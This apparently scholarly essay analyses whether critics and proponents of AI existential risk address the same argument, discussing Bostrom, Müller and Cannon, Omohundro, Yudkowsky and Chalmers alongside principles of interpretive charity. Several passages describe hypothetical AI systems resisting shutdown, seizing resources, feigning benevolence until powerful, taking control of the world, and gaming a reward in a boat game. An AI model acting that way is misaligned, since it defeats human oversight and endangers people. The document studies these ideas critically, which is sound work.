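# Do Critics and Proponents of AI Existential Risk Address the Same Argument?

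## The claims from which the arguments are built

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk claim that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. The worry dates back to at least 1951, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. No single text states the argument for everyone who accepts it. Authors start from different assumptions and reach conclusions of different strength, so a critic may refute one author's argument without affecting another's, and it is not always obvious when this has happened.

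The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rests it on three claims. The first AI system to far exceed human abilities might become the only power that counts in the world (a "singleton"). A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal ("orthogonality"). Very many different goals would give such a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources ("instrumental convergence"). In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) attacked what they called the standard argument, which they restated with only two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Their restatement keeps orthogonality but omits the singleton and instrumental convergence.

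Müller and Cannon could be right about the argument they wrote down without refuting Bostrom's. They object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises, because escaping human control takes a broad, general intelligence, and a system with that kind of intelligence could also reflect on its goals and revise them. To use this objection against Bostrom, a critic would have to show that becoming a singleton takes the same broad intelligence, which may be true. Müller and Cannon argue later in their paper, when they discuss instrumental convergence, that a system able to work out instrumental subgoals would be general enough to question its goals too, but applying the objection to Bostrom takes a further step. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online commentary that maps the debate as a diagram, notes both changes to Bostrom's premises but treats the two arguments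 as "essentially the same". Whether they are depends on what each claim commits its author to.

### Premises, conclusions and existential risk

An argument consists of premises, which its author asks others to accept, and a conclusion, which the premises are meant to support. It is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever the premises were true. A valid argument can have a false premise, as in "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly." A sound argument is valid and has only true premises.

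An argument can look valid but fail because a word changes meaning partway through. For example, every bank lends money, and the path runs along a bank, so the path runs along something that lends money. Müller and Cannon argue that if "intelligence" has two meanings in the argument for existential risk from AI, both premises can be true but the argument is invalid. If it has one meaning throughout, they argue, one of the premises is false and the argument is unsound. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that one meaning, skill at achieving goals, is enough for both premises. Even if the argument is invalid or unsound, its conclusion could still be true, and Müller and Cannon allow that there may be "another argument that we have not considered".

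Their two-premise version also has a gap that does not depend on the meaning of "intelligence". A machine could be beyond anyone's control and free to have any goal, yet never hurt anybody. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of the paper ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), Müller and Cannon filled the gap with an explicit conditional: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is existential risk. This is close to trivial if "risk" means only a possibility, since "any goals" includes the goal of killing everyone. But if "risk" means a substantial probability, the conditional needs a reason why a machine with an arbitrary goal would be likely to endanger people. Bostrom's reason is instrumental convergence, so removing it from the premises matters.

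Bostrom uses "existential risk" to cover both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if billions of people went on living under it. Müller and Cannon lean towards the extinction half of the definition and treat existential risk as one kind of catastrophic risk, a wider class that also includes very large and lasting damage that humanity survives. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, use "catastrophic" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Two authors can therefore disagree about "catastrophe from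 AI" while talking about different events.

### Claims about capability and power

An **intelligence explosion** is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. For example, an AI system might improve the software that trains its successor, which might then do the same job faster and better. The claim does not specify what the machines would pursue or how many of them there would be.

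A **discontinuity** is a sudden jump in AI capability, well above the previous trend. For example, the best systems might gain two points a year on a broad test of ability for a decade, then forty points in a month. People often conflate this with the intelligence explosion, but either could happen without the other. Self-improvement might produce growth that accelerates smoothly, without a sudden jump. And a human researcher might find an idea that produces one large jump, after which progress returns to its old pace.

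A **decisive strategic advantage** depends on how far the leader is ahead of everybody else. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The nearest historical examples are regional. One member of the reading group proposed the few hundred Spaniards who defeated the Aztec and Inca empires, but others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success.

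Grace listed three ways an AI project might get so far ahead: an abrupt jump, extremely fast progress (which Grace considered much like a jump), and growth that stays faster than the competition's for long enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same post, found the abrupt route conceivable but unlikely. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, because new technology normally spreads before a small group can exploit it alone. By the same reasoning, a team with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredth of the increase.

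An AI system could also cause a disaster without dominating the world. For example, it could destroy civilization and perish along with it. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) therefore introduces a weaker notion, a "major strategic advantage", which is an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An argument that uses this notion does not need the claim that any AI system will be able to take over the world, but its conclusion is about catastrophe, which may fall short of extinction.

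A **singleton** is a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specified that it could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain. It need not be a machine, since Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as well as a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else could count. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom thought a good one might be valuable because it could stop arms races and solve other problems that independent powers fail to solve. A singleton is therefore not in itself a catastrophe, so an argument for existential risk that uses one also needs a claim about its goals.

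Some of these claims about power can be true while others are false. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and Bostrom's book treats the existence of the advantage and its use as separate questions. Grace's reading group discussed a disputed example, the United States just after 1945, which did not become a singleton. One member thought its atomic monopoly might have been enough for world domination, and another thought the Soviet Union would have survived the loss of a few cities. Bostrom also describes how a singleton might form without any one party ever holding a decisive lead, if support for a world government built up gradually.

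*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* points out that an intelligence explosion could produce several rival superintelligences, and therefore no singleton, if growth is fast but not fast enough for one project to suppress the others. But Bostrom observed that if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts only slightly behind may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace added that copies of one very capable AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different companies and governments would control different copies. Grace called this the usual outcome for new technologies.

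In the opening case, a proof that no singleton will form would remove a premise of Bostrom's argument. The two-premise argument would survive, because several superintelligences could be out of human control just as one could.

### Claims about goals

**Orthogonality** is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The "more or less" is needed because a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The claim can therefore be true even if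 there are objective moral truths that any fully rational agent would act on, provided that a system can excel at these skills without being fully rational.

Orthogonality is a claim about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom noted in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He separately claimed that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating decimals of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. A critic can reject that claim and still accept orthogonality.

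**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that certain subgoals help with very many final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money is not part of that goal, but it would pay for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs. Bostrom's list of convergent subgoals also includes survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning and better technology. A system whose goal is to do nothing is an exception, since it has little use for resources. Bostrom also conceded that the presence of other superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understood. That concession links instrumental convergence to the singleton, because his clearest case of unlimited resource acquisition is a machine with no serious rivals.

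Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. If orthogonality were false and every sufficiently intelligent machine became benevolent, such machines might still gather resources to do good more effectively. If orthogonality were true but instrumental convergence false, the sand-counting machine might count its sand without interfering with anyone.

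**Misalignment** is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is sensible. In another experiment they describe, a system learned to pick up shields for protection against monsters and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Neither of these misaligned systems was dangerous. Misalignment threatens humanity only when combined with enough power to do great harm, whether that power comes from superior intelligence, large numbers of copies, or people who voluntarily hand over control. Orthogonality implies at most that misalignment could persist in a highly intelligent system.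 How people build and train such a system determines whether it does.

### Three strengths of conclusion

Authors who share all their premises may still draw conclusions of different strength. The weakest is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A much stronger one is that it probably will. Another is that it will unless someone stops it, and an author who concludes this can still be very optimistic about the outcome if they think people are likely to act.

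Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". Betz (2017), reconstructing the book's central argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, hedges twice, describing an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and existential catastrophe as a "plausible default outcome" of that explosion. Bales and colleagues report a range of views. A small group of pessimists take extinction to be the default, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing, and still others doubt that the risk reaches even that level. For the middle position, they cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070. They advise judging the arguments as attempts to show that a claim is plausible, not as proofs.

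Suppose a valid argument has four premises, each with an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That would be ample support for "could", and for most people a reason for alarm, but the premises alone would not establish "probably will". The 41% is a minimum, because the conclusion might also come true by some route that the argument leaves out. If a critic lowers the probability of each premise to 50%, the chance that all four are true falls to about 6%, which seriously weakens the case for "probably will" but does much less to weaken the case for "could".

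"Will unless stopped" is open to different objections from "probably will". One common reply to the worry about AI risk is that people design AI systems, can regulate them, and have every commercial reason to avoid causing a disaster. If that is correct, it counts heavily against "probably will", but it does not contradict "will unless stopped", because it describes people doing the stopping. The word "default" is ambiguous between the two claims, since some readers take it to mean "likely" and others "what happens if nobody intervenes".

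Premises vary in strength in the same way, and a weak premise cannot support a strong conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a shift from the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have hostile goals to the impression that it is likely to have them. A similar difficulty arose with the control premise in Müller and Cannon's 2021 critique. When they put the paper up for discussion, one reader took them to mean that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control, and objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. Müller replied that they had meant "definitely", but granted that the premise might not need to be so strong, in which case "the argument has a different shape".

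## Fidelity, charity and when an objection carries over

Before critics can object to an argument, they have to settle many questions about how to read it, such as whether Müller and Cannon meant "could" or "definitely". Authors seldom number their premises, so a critic usually works from a **reconstruction**, a restatement of the reasoning as explicit premises and a conclusion. **Fidelity** is how closely the reconstruction matches what the author said and is committed to. **Charity** means preferring the reading that makes the author's reasoning most reasonable. The two often favour the same reading. When they don't, a critic may respond to a weaker or stronger argument than the author's, leaving the author's own argument unanswered.

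### The principle of charity

The principle of charity began as advice to translators. Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, traced it to the philosopher Neil Wilson, who proposed in 1959 that when we are unsure what a name refers to, we should pick whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to a translator who meets a people whose language no outsider knows. Quine thought that if the translation has them asserting something absurd, the translator is more likely to be mistaken than they are.

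Donald Davidson went further and held that nobody can understand anyone else without charity. Lewiński (2012), in *The Paradox of Charity*, retells Davidson's example of Kurt, who assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. An observer who knows no German can work out that the words mean "it's raining", but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Without that assumption, Kurt might mean or believe almost anything.

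Someone reconstructing an argument in their own language has a much smaller problem. They understand nearly all the words and are unsure only about one term, or about whether a sentence is a premise or a joke. Michael Scriven still recommended charity here in his 1976 textbook, because it is fair to the author and because it saves work, since an author whose argument has been misread can easily reword it to escape the objection. Jonathan Adler later added that if the purpose is to find out whether the conclusion is true, the strongest statement of the argument gives the most severe test.

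Govier thought none of these reasons could support a general rule. On fairness, she gave the example of a Cold War newspaper columnist who wrote that nuclear weapons "will not disappear", which could mean never or not for a few decades. Readers might accept the weaker claim and gradually come to believe the stronger one, so she thought a critic with an audience should point out the ambiguity rather than quietly choose the safer reading. Saving work doesn't support a general rule either, because a critic who only wants to win over an audience in the author's absence may do best with the least sympathetic reading. She replied to Adler that a critic who improves the premises learns whether the conclusion follows from the new premises, not whether it follows from the original ones.

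Govier proposed moderate charity in place of Scriven's rule. If the wording, the context and what we know about the author support several readings equally, we should choose the one that gives the most plausible argument. If the evidence favours a worse reading, we should accept it. For example, someone who writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city "because" people at the zoo were unfriendly has generalized hastily, and we need not look for a better reading. But when the president of a nuclear company said that reactor waste could be "safely" buried, the word might have meant "with no risk at all" or "with a small, acceptable risk". The wording fitted both meanings equally well, so Govier took the more defensible one. Her reason was that people who argue are usually trying to give good reasons for what they believe, and we may presume so until we have evidence that they are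 not.

Her main worry about stronger charity was that readers would find only their own opinions in other people's texts. She borrowed an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is, at the same moment, here and not here. A translator who removed the contradiction would lose Hegel's point, which was that motion is paradoxical. Similarly, a critic who finds the idea of machines taking over absurd might "charitably" read an author as warning about companies that misuse AI, and never notice what the author was claiming. *Interpreting Arguments* (2002), a conference paper, makes the related point that there are many theories of rationality, so an instruction to read people as rational doesn't settle much until someone picks one.

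Ralph Johnson, another critic of Scriven, put the limit on charity this way: "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" He would have limited charity to fully expressed arguments by serious people on serious matters. Published arguments about human extinction are by serious people on a serious matter, but they often aren't fully expressed.

### Charity to one side of a dispute

Lewiński noticed that because most arguments are parts of disputes, an analyst can't always interpret the same word charitably for both sides. For example, some graduate students might be talking about a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't bad, since "some of us" got a ticket, and a sceptical friend asks how many. If "some" means one or more, the claim is easy to defend. If it means three or more, as it usually does in conversation, the claim may be false. An analyst who chooses "one or more" is being charitable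 to the speaker but makes the friend look like a quibbler, while choosing "three or more" favours the friend over the speaker.

Lewiński's solution gives charity a small role. He says analysts should rely on the text and context for as long as they can, then look for a reading that both parties accept. If there isn't one, charity should go to the person making the argument when the purpose is constructive, and to the critic when the purpose is to test a claim. He sometimes sides with the critic because vague speakers create the problem and can benefit from it, by conveying a strong message while keeping a weak one to fall back on.

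The literature on AI risk offers many opportunities for this. Suppose an author writes that advanced AI "may well" kill everyone. Reading this as "it isn't impossible" protects the claim from nearly every objection, and makes critics who argued that it is unlikely seem to have missed the point. Reading it as "it probably will" leaves the claim open to many more objections and makes those critics' reasons relevant. Lewiński says an analyst could assess a discussion under both readings, but warns that this multiplies the work. The extra work seems worth it for a handful of published arguments.

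### Unstated premises and the price of clarity

A reconstruction also has to be clear enough to evaluate. Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe a trade-off between accuracy (their word for fidelity), charity and clarity. An analyst's aim can range from recovering exactly what the author was arguing to building the best argument possible from the text. Brun and Betz give no formula for choosing a point in this range, and accept that several reconstructions of one text may be defensible.

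The trade-off is sharpest when an author leaves a premise unstated because readers can supply it. One way to fill the gap is to add what Brun and Betz call the "logical minimum", a premise of the form "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Adding it always makes the argument valid, but it often isn't a premise anyone would have had in mind.

Brun and Betz take their example from John Harsanyi's attack on the maximin principle, which John Rawls had defended. Under this principle, people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight might crash, so the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, and under maximin the person should choose New York. The weakest premise that would make this reasoning valid covers only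 these two jobs. Brun and Betz instead add the general rule about worst outcomes, which was the subject of the dispute, even though it is a stronger claim and easier to attack.

The conditional that Müller and Cannon added in the online discussion of their paper is very close to a logical minimum. Instrumental convergence would be the counterpart of the general rule about worst outcomes. It supplies the reason that the conditional leaves out, and exposes the argument to objections that the bare conditional avoids. Müller and Cannon defended their reconstruction by appealing to charity, but charity alone doesn't determine which premise Bostrom is committed to.

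Even a well-meaning analyst can misrepresent an argument by adding premises. Lewiński reports a warning by Douglas Walton and Chris Reed that this easily produces a kind of straw man, because it attributes to people something they never endorsed. Malone, in *Three Recalcitrant Problems of Argument Identification*, notes that logicians disagree about the criteria for adding premises. Brun and Betz suggest asking whether someone who holds the position could accept the new premise as more or less obvious in that context. If defenders of the argument would reject the only premise that would complete it, the argument is weak, and the analyst should say so.

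### Straw men and their relatives

A **straw man** is a weaker or distorted version of an opponent's argument, attacked in place of the real one. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give the example of a philosopher who suggests amending the way the American Philosophical Association runs job interviews, which are expensive and stressful. A colleague objects to abandoning the system completely, which nobody had proposed.

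Critics can also mislead while quoting everyone accurately. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, distinguished misrepresenting an argument from selecting a weak opponent and treating the victory as settling the debate. Later writers call the weak opponent or argument a **weak man**. For example, a supporter of local food says that it saves fuel, avoids intensive fertilizer and sustains nearby farms. A critic argues, perhaps correctly, that the fuel savings are tiny, then declares the whole movement ludicrous without addressing the other two reasons.

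Aikin and Casey add the **hollow man**, a silly position that the critic invents and attributes to nobody in particular, usually with the words "some say". For example, a columnist might write that "some people think children should never hear the word no" and then spend a page refuting that view.

They also describe the opposite error, the **iron man**, which improves an argument that doesn't deserve it. In a 2012 television interview, the American politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had correctly said that he did. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts outweighed his increases. That claim is much more defensible, but Cantor hadn't made it. Substituting it made Stahl's accurate criticism look ignorant, which is the same problem as in the concert ticket example.

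Aikin and Casey don't think distortion is always a fault. A music teacher who tells a student that the violin sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to good effect. They object when someone uses a distortion to end a discussion early or to make an opponent look incompetent. In a later chapter, *Straw man* (2017), they observe that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation. The correct representation is harder than usual to identify when a dozen authors defend the same conclusion. A critic of AI risk can quote one of them exactly and refute that author, but still mislead readers by implying that the others have been refuted too.

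### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

**Steelmanning** means rebuilding an opponent's argument in its strongest form before answering it. A character in Govier's philosophical dialogue *A Dialogic Exercise* defends something very similar. He reasons that if we want to know whether a conclusion is true, we should feel free to add any evidence and inferences that would support it, even if we started from one particular person's argument. Aikin and Casey accept much of this. They think the truth is more likely to emerge in argument with the most capable opponent, and that it makes sense to construct one if none is available. They also think that generous interpretation can help underrepresented groups get a hearing and help students see how a clumsy remark might become a good one.

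But an improved argument may be one that nobody holds. Refuting it does not show that the original author is wrong, because the author may reject the premise the critic supplied. Accepting it may give the author credit for the critic's work. The improvement also depends on what the critic finds plausible, which is itself in dispute. Aikin and Casey add that, in practice, improving bad arguments takes time, can encourage people to produce more of them, and can make earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man when they had described the argument correctly.

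Most of the disagreement over fidelity and charity goes away once the purpose is clear. Someone asking whether AI threatens humanity should use the best argument available, whoever thought of it, but judging whether a critic has answered Bostrom requires Bostrom's own argument, including its flaws. A steelman can still be useful for the second purpose if it is labelled as a new version with its own premises and, if it has any, its own defenders.

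One way to check fidelity is to let the other side judge. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" on Econlib (2011), named after Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The economist Paul Krugman had suggested that liberals can imitate conservatives but not the other way round. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. As The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him, Caplan took passing to mean being able to "state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", but admitted that the test was imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

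That limitation matters here because people who worry about AI don't all accept the same premises. A panel of them might approve a restatement that matches no published argument, or reject an exact restatement of Bostrom's because they no longer hold it. Asking the author would be better but not conclusive, since Lewiński points out that authors can be mistaken, vague or even dishonest about what they meant. He imagines someone who struggles to defend an ambiguous remark until a bystander proposes a better reading, then claims to have meant that all along. Authors' later clarifications are good evidence of what they now believe, but weaker evidence of the argument their critics read.

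### When two texts state the same argument

Nearly everyone who argues that AI is an existential risk reaches roughly the same conclusion. Whether they also share an argument depends on how arguments are counted. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments*, a 1998 conference paper, compares the logic textbooks of Irving Copi and Monroe Beardsley. Copi counted one argument for each conclusion, however many independent reasons support it, so by his method they do share one. Beardsley counted one for each connected structure of reasoning, even if it contained several conclusions.

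The *Individuation Of Arguments* paper rejects both methods as strictly incorrect. Anselm argued for God's existence in one way and Thomas Aquinas in several others. Suppose Anselm's proof fails and one of Aquinas's succeeds. If all their proofs are a single argument, it can't be called bad, because one proof succeeds, or good, because another fails, or mediocre, because one sound proof is enough. The paper therefore counts each inference, meaning each step from premises to a conclusion, as a separate argument. It accepts that we count by conclusions in everyday speech and that this usually does no harm.

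Saying that somebody has refuted "the argument for AI risk" can do harm. If we count arguments by their inferences, there are many arguments for AI risk, and some may fail while others succeed. But an argument doesn't become a different one just because another person makes it or it is made on another occasion. Simard Smith and Moldovan (2011), in *Arguments as Abstract Objects*, hold that the word "argument" refers to an object and not to an act of speech. If so, two people can make the same argument years apart and in different words.

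A strict standard would then count two texts as making the same argument only if every premise in each follows from the premises of the other, and likewise for the conclusions and the steps between them. Bostrom's argument and Müller and Cannon's fail this standard because nothing in Müller and Cannon's two-premise version implies instrumental convergence. Almost any two texts longer than a paragraph would also fail it, so sameness is too blunt a notion for deciding what a critic has achieved. It is more useful to ask which other versions each objection damages.

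### The transfer test

An objection **transfers** if it also damages a version of the argument that the objector did not have in mind. The test below follows from definitions in Brun and Betz. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises, and supports it if its conclusion is the same as one of those premises or entails it. One claim entails another if it could not be true while the other was false.

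An objection carries over to a second version of an argument if that version contains the premise the critic attacked, or a premise that entails it. For example, the claim that some AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage entails the claim that one could gain a major strategic advantage, because anything powerful enough to dominate the world completely could also do it catastrophic damage. A critic who shows that no AI system could gain even a major advantage has therefore also refuted any argument that relies on a decisive one.

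If claim Q entails claim P, logicians call Q the stronger claim. Refuting P also refutes Q, but Q can be false while P is true. Q can also never be more probable than P, so an objection that leaves P with a 5% chance of being true leaves Q with at most 5%. If the objection instead leaves Q with a 5% chance, P's chance is at least 5% and could be 90%. Critics naturally prefer to attack strong claims because they are easier to refute, but those refutations carry over least well to other claims.

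Even if the second version of an argument leaves out the attacked premise, its author may still use that premise to support one that is included. For instance, an argument might have the premise that AI systems will come to far exceed human abilities, and its author might defend this by predicting an intelligence explosion. If an objection defeats that prediction, an author who also expects human researchers to reach the same point more slowly can keep the premise, but has to expect slower progress and perhaps be less confident. If the author gave no other reason, the premise is left without support, although it could still be true.

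An objection that only criticizes an author's reasons for a premise carries over only to people who rely on the same reasons, because showing that someone has argued badly for a premise doesn't show that the premise is false.

Sometimes the second version of an argument contains only a weaker form of the premise that the critic attacked. The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false, so the critic has to check whether the grounds of the objection count against it too. Christiano argued against an abrupt decisive advantage on the grounds that new technology normally spreads before a small group can exploit it alone. This probably doesn't count much against a major advantage. Releasing an engineered disease doesn't require outcompeting the world economy, and if the technology spreads, more people and systems might be able to do it. Defences would spread too, so the objection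 still has some force. Evidence that AI systems could not act effectively without constant human help, by contrast, would count against both claims about equally.

Objections to an inference need separate treatment. The most important is the charge of equivocation, which says that a word changes meaning partway through the argument. Brun and Betz recommend marking the meanings with subscripts, as in "risk₁" for known probabilities and "risk₂" for unwanted outcomes. In Müller and Cannon's charge, "intelligence₁" would be the broad ability that includes reflecting on one's goals, and "intelligence₂" would be skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The charge carries over to a second version of the argument only if that version also needs both meanings and moves from one to the other as if they were the same.

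The presence of the word "intelligence" in the second version doesn't show that the charge of equivocation carries over. Suppose an author argues that people will hand over more and more decisions to cheap, competent AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. People would lose control without any system needing intelligence₁, so the charge wouldn't apply. An argument can also equivocate without using the word. An author could write "capability" throughout and still rely on a broad capability in one premise and a narrow one in the next.

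Even a successful objection may leave much of the risk in place if the outcome can happen in more than one way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a single AI system will seize control of the world, and an independent 10% chance that people will lose control by gradually handing it over. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. A critic who completely refutes the seizure scenario removes nearly two thirds of that risk, leaving 10%. An author who had put the total above one in four would have to retract that estimate, but an author who had claimed only that AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future would not have to retract anything.

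Now suppose that both routes depend on a shared premise, that AI systems will surpass people at most kinds of work, and that this premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a seizure of power has a 40% chance and a gradual handover 20%, independently of each other. Each route has the same overall probability as before, and the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 26%. Refuting the seizure of power still leaves a 10% chance of a gradual handover, while refuting the shared premise removes both routes. A critic who hopes to answer many versions together should therefore look for what they have in common, but a premise that every version entails is at least as probable as the strongest claims in any of them, and usually much harder to refute.

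## 1965 to 2014: from the intelligence explosion to the singleton

Bostrom's three claims began in separate arguments. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines would design ever better machines, without claiming that this would be a disaster. Around 2008, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that such machines would be dangerous even if nobody gave them a hostile goal. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote out an argument that superintelligence will come, and in 2012 and 2014 Bostrom argued about what would follow if it did. An objection to one of these authors may therefore not apply to the others at all.

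### Good's missing condition

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and was not written as a warning. Its most famous sentence describes this machine as the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

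The filmmaker James Barrat observed in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers almost always leave out this condition. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with this problem, ends the quotation just before it. So does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which also includes Good's forecast that somebody would probably build the machine by the end of the twentieth century.

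The restored condition shows that Good recognized people might fail to control the machine, but in the passage he gave no reason to expect that it wouldn't be docile. He had written in 1959 that an explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He therefore thought the machines' goals would matter a great deal, but had no theory of what they would be.

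Good later became much more pessimistic. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom relies on this claim about human politics.

### Drives and indifference

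Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, explained why a machine with a harmless goal might do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to take them, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to people. It also has a reason to keep its goal, just as an agent that loves books would resist a change that made it want to burn them.

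Omohundro thought that nearly all sufficiently powerful systems would come to behave like this, however they were originally designed. He based this on a theorem from economics about agents with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. A machine that can rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, and end up acting as if it were maximizing a single score for how good each outcome is.

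Bostrom took over much of Omohundro's list but relied less on the claim that advanced AI systems will make themselves consistent. He noted that an agent may have little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. Showing that advanced AI systems won't become perfectly consistent would therefore weaken Omohundro's argument more than Bostrom's. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because filing a tax return helps people achieve many goals but few feel a drive to do it.

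Omohundro's argument does not require a singleton, and its conclusion is conditional. He told the audience that careful design could produce systems with wisdom as well as intelligence, so he was warning about what will happen unless someone prevents it.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, criticized the habit of imagining AI systems as people. His example was old science fiction magazines that showed insect-like aliens carrying off attractive women, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same things as the human artist. He thought readers make the same mistake about AI, and suggested that two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. This is close to the idea Bostrom later named orthogonality. Yudkowsky also thought the word "intelligence" misleads people by making them picture a clever professor. He used it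 for everything that lets humans dominate other species, including persuasion and long-term strategy.

The chapter then describes an AI that neither loves nor hates people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It also describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted he could not calculate this precisely. He recommended preparing for them anyway, partly because plans designed for slow progress would fail badly if a jump came.

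Two years after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarized most of this in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They worried that AI systems might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive, such as all the available solar and nuclear energy, and they dismissed the idea of a resentful robot rebellion. They added that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since people would otherwise destroy it.

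Critics still had trouble finding an argument they could check. In late 2008, during an online debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson titled a post "What Core Argument?" The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument. Anyone who wanted one, he wrote, "basically has to construct it oneself". A critic who misstated the argument at that stage was therefore not necessarily being careless.

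### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected his conclusion to have to say which premise they were rejecting. He restated his 2010 argument in a reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. **Equivalence premise:** before long, there will be AI at the human level.
2. **Extension premise:** if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI above the human level ("AI+").
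3. **Amplification premise:** if there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI far above the human level ("AI++").
4. **Conclusion:** before too long, there will be AI++.

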